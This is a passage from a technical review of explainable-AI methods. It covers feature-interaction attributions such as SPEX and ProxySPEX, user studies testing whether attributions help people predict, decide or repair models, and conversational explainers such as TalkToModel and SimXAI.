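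Merging interacting pairs that share a feature is justified because a joint effect of three features also shows up in the pairs among them. But such pairs can also occur without a joint effect of all three. In ab + bc, a and c don't interact, yet merging puts them in one group with b. Tsang and colleagues consider this reasonable because it keeps the explanation compact.

Testing only two settings can also miss cases where some features cancel the effect of others. Suppose a and b together raise the output by 1 unless c or d is present, as in ab(1 − c)(1 − d). With all four present, the output is 0. Archipelago finds the pair a and b when c and d are absent, and the pair c and d when a and b are present, but no link between the pairs. It then gives 1 to a and b and 0 to c and d. The scores add up to 1 instead of 0, and nothing shows that c and d cancelled the effect of a and b. Tsang and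 colleagues assume such cases don't occur, arguing that a meaningless blank is unlikely to interact with real words. That seems plausible for a blank, but less so when the baseline is another applicant's income.

The test with known answers doesn't check this assumption, because its four artificial functions were designed to suit the two settings that Archipelago examines. Archipelago ranked the interacting pairs perfectly in all four functions. On three of them, the rival methods scored between 0.50 and 0.78, where random guessing would score 0.5.

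SHAP-IQ covers every group of features and uses each model run for all of them. Fumagalli and colleagues rewrite an interaction index as a weighted sum of the model's outputs over all sets of features. For a pair, an output counts positively if both features or neither were present, and negatively if only one was. The weight depends on how many other features were present. A single run on a 100-word text with half its words masked therefore updates all 4,950 pair scores. Older sampling methods for two of the indices need many runs per update.

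With random sampling, the estimates are right on average. After K runs, the probability of an error larger than ε is at most σ²/(Kε²), where σ² measures how much the weighted outputs vary. Halving the guaranteed error at the same probability takes four times as many runs. The software must also store a score for every group of features up to the chosen order. Kang and colleagues put its practical limit at about 20 features.

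### Searching for the few groups that matter

SPEX, from Kang's team, borrows from error correction in digital communications. It describes the model's output as a sum of terms, one for each group of features. A group's term has a coefficient, which counts positively when an even number of the group's features are present and negatively when the number is odd. The method assumes that nearly all the coefficients are close to zero and that the large ones belong to small groups. It then works as follows:

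1. The software runs the model on three sets of 256 masked inputs. The masks follow a pattern that lets a quick calculation sort all possible groups into 256 bins and find the sum of the coefficients in each bin. If few groups matter, many bins contain just one large coefficient.
2. To find out which group it belongs to, the software repeats each set with certain features switched between hidden and visible. Switching an odd number of a group's features reverses the sign of its coefficient. The sequence of reversals identifies the group, much as a bar code identifies a product.
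3. An error-correcting code determines which features to switch, so that the software can identify small groups even if other terms have corrupted some of the signs. For 100 features, this takes 41 versions of each set, or 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 runs. Switching one feature at a time would take 101 versions.
4. Once it has found a group, the software subtracts its coefficient from every bin that contains it. This may leave another large coefficient alone in its bin, so the search continues until it finds no more.

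The result is a surrogate model with few terms, from which one can calculate any of the indices above. If many groups matter, most bins contain several large coefficients and the decoding can fail.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, replace SPEX's coded masks with random ones and its decoder with decision trees. They run the model on the masked inputs, train a large collection of small trees to predict its outputs, and convert the trees exactly into the kind of terms SPEX uses. They then keep the largest terms and sometimes re-estimate their coefficients by regression. About 200 terms were enough in two of their tasks.

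A decision tree splits on one feature at a time, so it finds a group easily if part of the group already helps to predict the output. ProxySPEX therefore needs a hierarchy, in which an important group of three contains important pairs. To check this, Butler's team took the strongest groups in 20 examples from each of two tasks and removed one feature at a time. More than 80% of the resulting smaller groups were also among the strongest. Part of this hierarchy comes from how SPEX writes its terms. It turns the product bc into a constant plus terms for b, c and the pair, all of equal size. The hierarchy isn't guaranteed, though, and the trees did poorly in a simulation with ten groups of five features and no smaller terms.

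### How well the surrogates predict the model

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX by hiding words and sentences in 160 film reviews and in 100 examples from each of two question-answering datasets. HotpotQA requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP requires operations such as counting or sorting over a paragraph. The models were DistilBERT for the reviews and Llama 3.2 for the questions. The team scored each explanation on 10,000 random masks per example using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average output, and negative for worse ones.

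| Task | Input length | Model runs | SPEX | Banzhaf values | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 16,000–22,000 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews | 64–127 words | 28,000–31,000 | 0.87 | 0.66 | −1.17 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | About 43,000 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP | 256–511 words | 35,000–39,000 | 0.48 | 0.44 | −5.29 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 16,000–22,000 | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
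| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 28,000–31,000 | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

Banzhaf values are single-feature scores like Shapley values, but they give every set of features equal weight. They are the fairest comparison for SPEX because Kang's team fitted them to random masks like those in the test. SHAP's very low scores mostly reflect a mismatch with the test, since SHAP concentrates on nearly empty and nearly full inputs, while a random mask hides about half the words. SPEX's advantage over Banzhaf values ranged from 0.49 on short HotpotQA inputs to 0.04 on the DROP paragraphs in the table.

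SPEX had an even smaller advantage over an exhaustive search for pairs, where such a search was possible. On reviews of 32 to 63 words, SPEX scored 0.93, while an index that scored every pair reached 0.90. On HotpotQA inputs of 32 to 63 sentences, SPEX scored 0.57 and the index 0.59. Larger groups evidently added little at these lengths. The main benefit of SPEX is that it can handle inputs for which scoring every pair is too slow.

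ProxySPEX aims for the same accuracy with fewer model runs. Butler and colleagues tested it on reviews and DROP paragraphs of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA inputs of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned photographs with 60 to 85 words and image patches. For n features, they allowed between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n runs. The question-answering results are harder to reproduce because the paper names different Llama models in its main text and its appendix.

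With these budgets, ProxySPEX predicted the outputs about 15% to 25% better on average than LASSO, a regression that gives each feature one score and sets many scores to zero. ProxySPEX kept improving as the number of runs grew, but LASSO stopped. SPEX became competitive with LASSO only at the larger budgets. On the reviews and the captioned photographs, ProxySPEX matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. It was only about three times as fast as SPEX on the reviews and five times as fast on the photographs, because training the trees also takes time. All six people who developed ProxySPEX had also worked on SPEX, so this comparison isn't independent.

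Butler's team also used ProxySPEX to decide which parts of a language model to remove. The features were 96 attention heads (components that move information between words) in three layers of a Llama model with 8 billion weights. The team switched off random sets of heads 5,000 times, measured the model's accuracy on 120 history questions each time, and used the explanations to choose which heads to keep. On new questions, the models pruned with ProxySPEX were more accurate than those pruned with single scores. The interaction scores were useful for an engineering decision, but a program made that decision, so nobody had to read them.

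### Can people read interaction scores?

Readers must do some arithmetic to use a list of interaction scores. Suppose a lender adds a penalty of 4 if an applicant has a short credit history, high credit use or both, and one applicant has both. Her exact scores are 4 for history, 4 for use and −4 for the pair. To find out how much her penalty would fall if she corrected only her credit use, she must add up every score that includes it, which gives 4 − 4 = 0. If she overlooks the score for the pair, she will expect a drop of 4. With 200 terms, few people are likely to do such sums without a computer. Butler and colleagues concede that interactions are "more difficult to parse" than single scores, and Kang and colleagues say that working through them by hand can be slow.

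Even the sign of a pair's score is easy to misread. Tsang and colleagues discuss the review "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", for which Shapley-Taylor gives positive scores to pairs of negative words. In an invented example, "bad" alone lowers the output by 2, "awful" alone lowers it by 2, and the two together lower it by 3, so the interaction is −3 + 2 + 2 = 1. The positive score is correct because the second word lowers the output by less when the first is already present. But a reader who sees "bad, awful" in green may conclude that the model treats the phrase as praise. Archipelago would show −3, the effect of the whole pair, which matches what the reader expects but doesn't reveal the overlap.

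To compare methods, Tsang's team checked their scores against human annotations. For sentiment, they correlated each method's scores for phrases with ratings that people had given the same phrases on a five-point scale. For photographs, they tested whether each method gave higher scores to the regions that people had labelled as the object the network named, with 0.5 as the result of guessing. They used only the highest and lowest 10% of each method's scores. The preprint reports:

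| Method | Correlation with phrase ratings | Agreement with object labels |
|---|---|---|
| Archipelago | 0.836 | 0.919 |
| Integrated Gradients, summed over the group | 0.737 | 0.786 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.286 | 0.626 |
| Shapley interaction index | −0.018 | 0.530 |

These results measure plausibility, because the annotators rated phrases and outlined objects without knowing what the model had used. If a network recognises wolves by the snow, an accurate explanation highlights the snow and gets a lower score. Tsang and colleagues want explanations that agree with "human prior belief" so that users don't mistake a working model for a broken one. That is reasonable when the model works, but such agreement would hide the fault in a broken model.

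The comparison also favours Archipelago's kind of score, because a phrase rating describes the sentiment of the whole phrase and Archipelago's score is the effect of the whole group. Shapley-Taylor's pair score is the part of the effect that the single words don't explain, so there is no reason to expect it to match the rating. Its low correlation with the ratings is fair evidence that people will misread the score if nobody explains it, but not that the score is wrong.

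Kang and colleagues' comparison with human labels has the same limitation. On HotpotQA, SPEX recovered more of the sentences that annotators had marked as necessary for the answer than did two indices that scored every group of up to three sentences. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest group of three matched the three marked sentences exactly. This match makes the explanation easy to accept, but it doesn't show that the model used those sentences, because a language model may have learned the answer in training or may reach it in another way.

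A debugging example from Kang's team is closer to practical use. They altered the trolley problem, an ethical puzzle, so that the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, leaving no reason to pull the lever. Their version ends with a sentence saying that pulling it may cause strain because "you haven't yet stretched". Llama 3.2 answered correctly in 11.8% of 1,000 trials. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence and found a joint effect among "you", "haven't" and "yet", while SHAP gave its most negative scores to words such as "pulling" and "lever". When the team deleted the last sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8%.

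Deleting the sentence confirmed that it was doing harm, but an engineer could have found this with far fewer runs by deleting the sentences one at a time. The readers in this example had also built the method. In their experiments, Tsang's, Kang's and Butler's teams compared explanations with model outputs, existing labels or the accuracy of pruned models. They did not measure whether other people could use the scores to predict a model's outputs or find its errors.

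## Do attributions help the people who read them?

Several experiments, most of them between 2020 and 2024, have tested whether single-feature attributions help people. To measure usefulness, researchers asked participants to predict the model's output (a test of simulatability), make decisions with its advice, find or repair its faults, or say how well they understood it.

### What an experiment has to compare

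Anyone can guess that a classifier will call "a dull, lifeless film" negative, because classifiers usually get easy cases right. A test of simulatability, which is how well people can predict a model's output, therefore has to measure their predictions without explanations too. It also needs many of the model's mistakes, so that people can't succeed just by giving the right answer themselves. A test of whether people can spot faulty models has to include sound ones, because someone who rejects every model will catch all the faulty ones.

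Experiments that test whether explanations improve decisions need a group that sees the model's advice without the explanation. Suppose doctors classify 70% of scans correctly alone, and 80% when they see a model's answer with a saliency map. The answer alone might account for the whole gain. If doctors who see only the answer score 83%, adding the map made decisions worse.

This may be why summaries of the evidence seem to disagree. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which explanations significantly improved people's performance. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) cites a review that found only nine suitable studies among hundreds. In that review, people given advice with an explanation did not classify significantly better than people given advice alone. These findings can both be true if most of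 the benefit comes from the advice.

A group that gets the same advice without charts still has less to look at than a group with charts, and a chart may make people slow down or feel more confident whatever its content. A placebo explanation controls for this. It looks like a real explanation but its numbers are random, so if people do better with the real one, the presence of a chart can't be the reason. This control is as necessary for ratings of understanding as for performance, because people may rate any tidy chart highly.

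### Predicting the model

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested simulatability with 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One classifier labeled excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. Half of the classifiers' predictions in the test were wrong, so a participant who always gave the correct label would have scored 50%.

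In the first kind of test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the new cases again. In the second kind, students saw an input and the model's prediction for it, and predicted what the model would do with an edited version. They did this once without an explanation of the original prediction and once with one.

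Without explanations, students predicted the model correctly 62.7% of the time on reviews and 70.7% on census records. Hase and Bansal compared LIME with three other kinds of explanation. Anchor gives a rule that almost guarantees the prediction, the prototype method shows a similar known case, and the decision-boundary method shows edits that would change the answer. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% margins:

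| Explanation | Film reviews | Census records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +11.25 ± 8.83 |
| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 |
| All four combined | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 |

LIME on census records is the only clear gain in the table, and it is less certain than it looks. With ten comparisons, the simplest correction for multiple testing requires a p-value below 0.005, and LIME's was 0.014. Practice may also explain part of the gain, because students saw the material again before their second predictions and no group did so without explanations. The effect of practice was probably small, though, since the other nine changes average about 2 points. The margins of error are also wide enough that LIME could have helped by 10 points on reviews without the experiment detecting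 it.

Two of the edited reviews suggest when word scores help. The model judged "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" to be positive, and LIME gave "funny" and "moment" positive weights and "sucks" −0.23. The edit kept the positive words and replaced "sucks" with "bothers", so readers could infer from the weights that the prediction would stay the same, and it did. With a LIME or prototype explanation, five of six answers were right, up from three of six.

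In the other review, replacing "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid" changed the prediction from positive to negative. LIME had listed all three original words, but with weights below 0.04 each, so a reader had no reason to expect the change. LIME's weights estimate the effect of removing a word, not of replacing it with another. After seeing explanations of various kinds, people gave only seven correct answers out of 13.

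### A placebo chart

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, recruited 796 people through Amazon's crowdsourcing site. In each of ten rounds, participants saw explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb prices and chose the model they thought would be more accurate in the real world. The researchers had trained one model on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, then tested both on New York listings, where the New York model did better.

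All explanations were bar charts in the same style. One group saw SHAP values and another saw random numbers. Two further groups saw charts of ridge and lasso regressions, which are linear models that penalise large coefficients. In those two groups, the regression was itself the model that people had to judge. About half the participants saw listings with 19 numeric features, and the rest saw listings with eight more, mostly categories. The table shows how often people chose the better model:

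| Chart | Numeric features only | With eight more features | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

The placebo group's 60.2% is odd, because random numbers can't help anyone choose. Dinu and colleagues suggest that people picked the model with the lower error on the screen, despite instructions not to. That rule gives the right answer for five of the ten numeric listings and six of the ten longer ones, which almost exactly matches the placebo group's scores.

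SHAP's 69.5% success rate was 9.3 points above the placebo's, less than half its gain of nearly 20 points over chance. On the numeric listings, SHAP beat the placebo by only 3.1 points. This is some evidence that SHAP can help untrained people choose between models, but the experiment used only ten listings, and which listing people saw affected their success more than almost any other factor. The number of features in the chart had no detectable effect.

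### Deciding and repairing

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Chen and colleagues compared attributions with examples. Non-experts predicted incomes from census records and professions from short biographies. Some got a model's advice with saliency scores, others with similar cases from the training data. Only the examples improved overall accuracy on either task. On the income task, people with saliency scores did slightly worse on average than a control group which, in Kenny and colleagues' account, had no AI advice. Not all of these differences were statistically significant.

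Examples probably have an advantage because they can give some evidence about whether the advice is right. In Kenny and colleagues' reconstruction of the task, each example came with its true label and the model's prediction for it. If the model got a very similar person's income wrong, that is a reason to doubt its current prediction. A list of scores shows which features raised the prediction, but someone who doesn't know how those features relate to income can't tell from the list whether the prediction is correct.

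Attributions did no better when people had to repair a model. In a 2024 study by Bhattacharya and colleagues, 70 healthcare professionals edited a diabetes model's training data and retrained it. One group had a dashboard with SHAP-based feature importance and decision rules, another had statistics about the data and its quality, and a third had both. The group with both produced significantly more accurate models than either of the others, and the SHAP group had the lowest published average. Because every group had a dashboard, the study can't show whether the SHAP dashboard was better than none. The result fits with Adebayo and colleagues' deployment study, in which SmoothGrad maps didn't help 200 people spot faulty dog-breed classifiers.

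### Feeling that one understands

People's ratings of an explanation are a poor guide to whether it helped them. Hase and Bansal asked students to rate on a seven-point scale how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". The combined explanations were among the top-rated, but they didn't clearly improve the students' predictions. A rise in rating from 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points on reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 points on census records. A modest link between ratings and accuracy is therefore possible, but Hase and Bansal found no evidence of one.

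Pafla and colleagues found a negative link between trust and performance in an experiment with a question-answering system. They showed 136 people answers to questions about passages of text, with one type of explanation or none. The explanations were either words highlighted by Integrated Gradients, by conservative LRP (another gradient-based method) or by other people, or text written by ChatGPT. Differences in performance between the groups were not significant. The Integrated Gradients group did best on average, although it rated its explanations lowest for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust. Two groups without any explanation did better on average than those with conservative LRP, human highlighting or ChatGPT's text.

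Across all participants, those who trusted the AI less and were less satisfied with the explanations generally performed better. This was largely because the researchers made half of the AI's answers wrong, so distrust helped. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, the same distrust would have made their performance worse. The experiment does show that an explanation can satisfy people without helping them notice a wrong answer.

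A newer idea is to keep the chart and have a language model add text that interprets it. Truss's team tested this by showing 128 people seven charts, including SHAP plots, a LIME chart and heat maps, once alone and once with text by GPT-5.6 Sol. With the text, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Adjusting for presentation order and scenario gave gains of 0.35 and 0.26. An earlier run with 63 people and text by GPT-4o found similar gains, so the effect on ratings seems real.

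Truss and colleagues didn't measure whether people understood the charts, detected errors, or relied on the model when they should have. Participants didn't have to answer questions about the charts, so they may have understood them better or only felt that they did, as the researchers acknowledge. The study also didn't test whether trust rose more for correct predictions than for wrong ones, so higher trust isn't clearly an improvement.

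The texts also did more than explain the charts, because GPT-5.6 Sol was prompted to present the charts as decision support and to include any accuracy improvements from the original studies. The text for a circuit-board heat map included the claim that such maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. A claim like that could raise trust even in someone who ignored the rest of the text. The study had no placebo text, such as one of the same length that praised the system without interpreting the chart. The circuit-board text is about 200 words long, but across the study people spent only about 5% longer on pages with text, a difference that could be due to chance. Some may have skimmed the text, or read it instead of studying the chart.

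### Trained users on narrow tasks

Defenders of attributions can object that most of these participants were novices, often doing unfamiliar tasks. The best evidence for this objection comes from Senoner and colleagues, whose experiments Truss's team counts among the few with domain experts doing real work. Saliency maps improved their performance at finding manufacturing defects and at medical imaging.

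According to the circuit-board text, inspectors in the factory experiment found 82.0% of defects without heat maps and 93.0% with them, and their balanced accuracy rose by 7.7 points. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on faulty and sound boards, so these figures imply that inspectors passed 95.2% of sound boards without heat maps and 99.6% with them. A language model wrote that text, so the exact numbers are less certain than the finding that the maps helped.

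The task suits heat maps unusually well. When a map marks a connector in yellow, an inspector can see within seconds whether it is crooked or missing. Pafla and colleagues cite an argument by Fok and Weld that feature scores typically don't let people verify a model's advice. Circuit boards are an exception, but the argument mostly holds for loans, because learning that an applicant's savings raised her score by 0.3 doesn't help a lender check whether she will repay. The defence therefore holds where a trained person can inspect the highlighted part and judge it independently, but it doesn't show that experts benefit from attributions in general.

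### Does fidelity predict usefulness?

An accurate explanation can be useless to its readers. In the Airbnb experiment, the ridge regression charts were exact because the model they explained was itself a ridge regression. Yet with the longer listings, people who saw these charts chose correctly 46.7% of the time, compared with 60.2% for people who saw random numbers. The two groups were judging different models, so the charts may not be the only reason for the gap. Still, novices evidently couldn't tell from exact coefficients which model would fail in another city.

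An explanation that contains no information about the model can also be persuasive. The people who highlighted passages for Pafla and colleagues were not describing any network's calculations, and their highlighting overlapped little with the machine maps. Participants still found the human highlighting more helpful than the machine maps for explaining the AI's answers. Sensible-looking highlighting may make an AI's wrong answer more convincing.

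How much fidelity matters depends on what the reader is trying to do. People who want to predict or repair a model need true information about it, though that may not be enough. But a map that marks a damaged connector helps an inspector even if the classifier relied on something else. A high fidelity score is therefore a reason to try an explanation on engineers who want to fix the model, but it is little evidence of whether the explanation will improve someone's decisions. Finding that out requires an experiment with people doing the task.

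### AI models as stand-in participants

Such experiments are slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) trains a second network to predict the original model's outputs from the inputs and the highest-ranked features. It treats explanations that improve these predictions more as more useful to people, because earlier work found a positive correlation between such scores and human evaluations. But a network trained on thousands of explanations may learn patterns in them that no reader would notice.

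More recent work skips the training and prompts a language model to make predictions in place of the reader. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that such simulators mostly do the classification task themselves. The classifier had got half of the test cases wrong, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets. To score that high, they must have matched more than 40% of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the same texts are hard for both.

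Explanations added little to what the simulators could already predict. LIME scores improved the predictions of one simulator, Qwen-3.5-9B, by a small but statistically significant amount. Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4 gave similar results, while Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite pattern. Very different explanations could score the same. For a classifier of professions, one method gave dental terms as evidence for "dentist" and another gave academic terms as evidence against it, but both had an average score of 0.712. The gains were clearest on a dataset of easily confused emotions, where the simulator had more trouble guessing the answer.

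Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_1" is the obvious fix, but it creates another shortcut. Poché and colleagues tested a dummy explanation that revealed which profession each label stood for and nothing about how the classifier worked. It beat every real method they compared it with. They recommend including a dummy like this in any test with hidden labels, and using more examples that the classifier gets wrong. The dummy acts as a placebo control, and it's hard to see how one could trust a ranking of methods without it.

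Kenny's team make the broadest case for using models in place of human participants. They rebuilt five human studies as prompts, asked 14 multimodal models to act as participants, and checked whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people had. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order), averaged 0.65 over all models and studies, and every model's average was positive.

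That is less impressive than it sounds, because three of the studies compared only three conditions. Three conditions can be ranked in six ways, and half of those correlate positively with any given ranking. On the income task, people did best with examples, next best in the control group and worst with saliency scores. Nine of the 14 models had a correlation of exactly 0.5, so each swapped one neighbouring pair. If a model swapped the last two, it wrongly ranked saliency scores above the control group, which is the most important comparison for judging whether attributions help.

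The substitution fitted the human setting worst in two cases. On the biographies, the models were so accurate without help that advice and explanations could barely improve their answers, so Kenny and colleagues left that task out of their main analysis. On the diabetes model, two recent Claude models had correlations of −0.5. The feedback there was coarse because accuracy was calculated from only 116 patients, so each patient changed it by 0.86 percentage points. In a check of 420 responses, 21% contradicted numbers that the model had just received.

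In the income and biography tasks, the control prompt contained no AI advice, while the other prompts contained both advice and an explanation, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the explanation. The models also received attributions as written numbers, which leaves out the difficulty of reading a chart or heat map.

Kenny's team recommend the method for choosing which explanations to test on people, and don't expect it to replace user studies. In their analysis of 26 pairs of conditions, the models were more likely to reproduce the order found in people when the human difference was large. This suggests the method will be least reliable for small differences, which are also the hardest to settle in user studies. Most of the measured effects of attributions on people are small or uncertain, so the models are more likely to get their direction wrong.

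## Why explain by dialogue, and how does a conversational explainer work?

Most of the explanations in those experiments were static charts, maps or texts that people couldn't ask questions about. A lender who sees that savings raised an applicant's score by 0.3 may want to know what would happen if the applicant saved twice as much, which the chart doesn't show. A conversational explainer takes such questions in ordinary language, runs explanation methods on the model and reports the results. It is usually built on methods such as SHAP and LIME, so it can make them easier to use but doesn't make them more accurate.

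### How people explain things to each other

Much of the theoretical case for dialogue comes from Tim Miller's survey of the social sciences, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Miller concludes that explanations between people are contrastive, selected and social. Someone who asks why an event happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something else. They expect a few causes rather than a complete list, and the explainer adapts the answer to what the listener seems to believe.

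The comparison can change the answer completely. Suppose an applicant's score is 3a + 2b and she has a = 1 and b = 1. Compared with someone who has a = 0 and b = 1, she scores 3 points higher, entirely because of a. Compared with someone who has a = 1 and b = 0, she scores 2 points higher, entirely because of b. *Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter paper by Miller and co-authors, cites Lipton's argument that questions comparing two cases are often easier to answer, because one only has to know how the cases differ. An attribution's baseline is a comparison of this kind, but a developer usually fixes it before anyone asks a question. In a dialogue, the applicant could choose it herself.

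This argument supports interaction more than chat. Miller notes in a footnote to his survey that a social explanation need not be in natural language. A web form that let the applicant pick a comparison would also meet much of his description. *SIMXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites him, among others, for a consensus that explanations should be conversational, though his account doesn't require conversation in words.

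Sokol and Flach (2020), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, want users to control what an explanation contains. In their view, a tool that lets people zoom in on a chart or switch between charts is interactive, but its explanations are not. Their own system, Glass-Box, answers spoken or typed questions about a decision tree trained on German credit data. A user plays one of ten fictional applicants and can ask four kinds of question:

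- "Why?" returns the shortest list of changes that would reverse the decision.
- "Why despite?" does the same but leaves out features that the user names.
- "Why given?" requires the changes to include features that the user names.
- "What if?" gives the decision after a change that the user chooses.

An applicant who is told that she would have got the loan if she were older can ask for an explanation that leaves out age. If she keeps asking, Glass-Box lists longer sets of changes until none are left. It reads its answers directly from the decision tree, so they are accurate about the model, which is much harder to achieve for a neural network.

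Sokol and Flach collected informal comments from 17 people at a conference and a public festival. Many were satisfied with the answers, but some worried that, although they could question a decision, they couldn't argue with the system when they thought the decision was wrong.

### What practitioners wanted

Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, interviewed 26 people who regularly used explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP. Fourteen were doctors who also did research and worked with models that diagnose disease. The other 12 were policy researchers who worked with models for financial decisions such as loan approvals. Only 11 said they understood the technical details of LIME, and none understood how any other method worked. The interviewees typically looked at the five to eight features with the highest scores.

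Of the 26, 24 brought up interactive dialogue before the interviewers mentioned it, and 25 wanted it. One complained that it was "extremely frustrating" to get a single explanation and be unable to follow it up. The interviewees also largely agreed on what such a system should do:

| Requirement | People who agreed, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Users don't have to learn or write commands | 24 |
| The system says how accurate its explanation is | 24 |
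| The system remembers the context and takes follow-up questions | 23 |
| Answers come in real time | 21 |
| The system chooses which explanation method to run | 17 |

The interviews are good evidence that these practitioners found static explanations frustrating, but they don't show that dialogue would help them understand a model better. The practitioners were comparing tools they knew with one they imagined, and nobody tested their understanding. People's opinions of explanations have been a poor guide to performance before, as in Pafla and colleagues' experiment. Three of the five researchers who ran the interviews also worked on a conversational explainer, TalkToModel, so they had an interest in the answer.

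Many interviewees said they wanted to question a model as they would a colleague. A conversational explainer lets them ask questions, but a separate program, rather than the model itself, answers them after running tests on the model. The quality of the answer depends on whether this program interprets the question correctly, runs a suitable test and reports the result accurately.

### From a question to a program

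Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) describe TalkToModel in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*. It works with classifiers for tabular data. For example, a doctor with a model that predicts diabetes might ask, "What are the three most important features for people older than thirty-five?"

1. A language model called T5 translates the question into a short program, *filter age greater than 35 and topk 3*.
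2. The software runs the program. The first operation selects the patients over 35. The second computes feature attributions for the model's predictions on them and finds the three features that rank highest.
3. The software puts the result into a template, which states that the answer is for data where age is greater than 35 and then lists the features.

If the doctor next asks about "these people", the program can include an operation that retrieves the last filter, so she doesn't have to repeat the age limit. TalkToModel has 24 operations, including ones that change a feature's value, look for patterns in the model's errors, find changes that would reverse a prediction, and compute interactions between features.

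T5 has to learn the feature names in each new dataset, so Slack and colleagues wrote 687 question templates with gaps. The software fills the gaps with names and values from the dataset, typically producing 20,000 to 40,000 pairs of questions and programs for training. When T5 translates a real question into a program, the software restricts its output to words that keep the program valid.

To test the translation, Slack and colleagues wrote 50 questions for each of three datasets and had crowd workers rephrase them. The largest version of T5 produced exactly the right program for 76.8% of the questions about diabetes, 66.4% of those about reoffending and 63.5% of those about credit. When the right program had a structure that was missing from the training data, the figures fell to 51.2%, 24.1% and 44.6%. Slack and colleagues call the overall accuracy high, but T5 failed to match the expected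 program for about a quarter to just over a third of the questions. Exact matching is a strict test, though, because it rejects a program that differs from the expected one even if both would return the same answer.

Restricting T5 to valid programs prevents crashes, but it also lets a misunderstood question get a normal-looking answer. In an example from Nguyen's team, a user of the diabetes model asked what would happen if a patient's glucose were 50, and then, "What if it was 105?" TalkToModel kept glucose at 50, set the patient's body mass index to 105 and predicted diabetes. With glucose at 105, the prediction was no diabetes. The template did state both values, so an attentive user could have spotted the mistake.

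### Which attribution the user gets

As most of the interviewees wanted, TalkToModel chooses the attribution method itself unless the user asks for a particular one. It runs LIME with four settings and Kernel SHAP, then scores each result by adding small random changes to the features it ranks highest:

score = Σ average of | f(x) − f(x + noise on the top k features) |, for k = 1 to K

K is half the number of features, rounded down. The software keeps the attribution with the highest score. If the best scores are nearly equal, it keeps the one whose ranking changes less when the input changes slightly.

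This procedure favours attributions that predict the effects of small changes. For example, if f = min(1, a) + 0.1b, with a = 2 and b = 1, a small change to b affects the output but a small change to a does not, so an attribution that ranks b first gets the higher score. Yet compared with a baseline of 0, a contributes 1 of the total output of 1.1. A user who asks why the output is so high needs to hear about a, but the procedure would select an answer that puts b first.

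Slack and colleagues report that the selected attributions were more faithful than LIME or SHAP alone. On the diabetes data, changing the features ranked in the top half moved the prediction by 0.107 on average with the selected attributions and by 0.083 with SHAP. But the software had selected the attributions using a very similar measure, so this result was to be expected. The procedure can also use different methods for different patients, and a doctor comparing two patients' scores may not realise that a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things.

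### One language model instead of a parser and templates

SimXAI, the system from Nguyen's team, replaces TalkToModel's parser and templates with one language model that can call functions. The developers used an existing version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, without further training. The language model receives the user's question, the conversation so far and a written description of each function. It selects a function, takes the inputs from the question or earlier turns, and asks the user for anything missing. The function then runs on the model being explained or its data, and the language model writes a reply based on the result. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes an initial system with much the same design.

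SimXAI has 11 functions, based on a bank of questions that other researchers compiled from interviews with practitioners. One returns the model's prediction. Five concern a single case: why the model made this prediction, why it didn't make another, what would change it, what would leave it the same, and what would happen after a given edit. The other five describe the model's overall behaviour, its performance, its data, its training and design, and the meaning of its outputs. None is specifically for feature interactions, although developers can add functions.

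Nguyen and colleagues tested how often SimXAI chose the right function:

| Test | Questions | Right function |
|---|---|---|
| Single questions | 462 | 86% |
| Short conversations | 26 | 88% |
| Long conversations about sentiment | 40 | 92.5% |
| Long conversations about heart rate | 31 | 96% |

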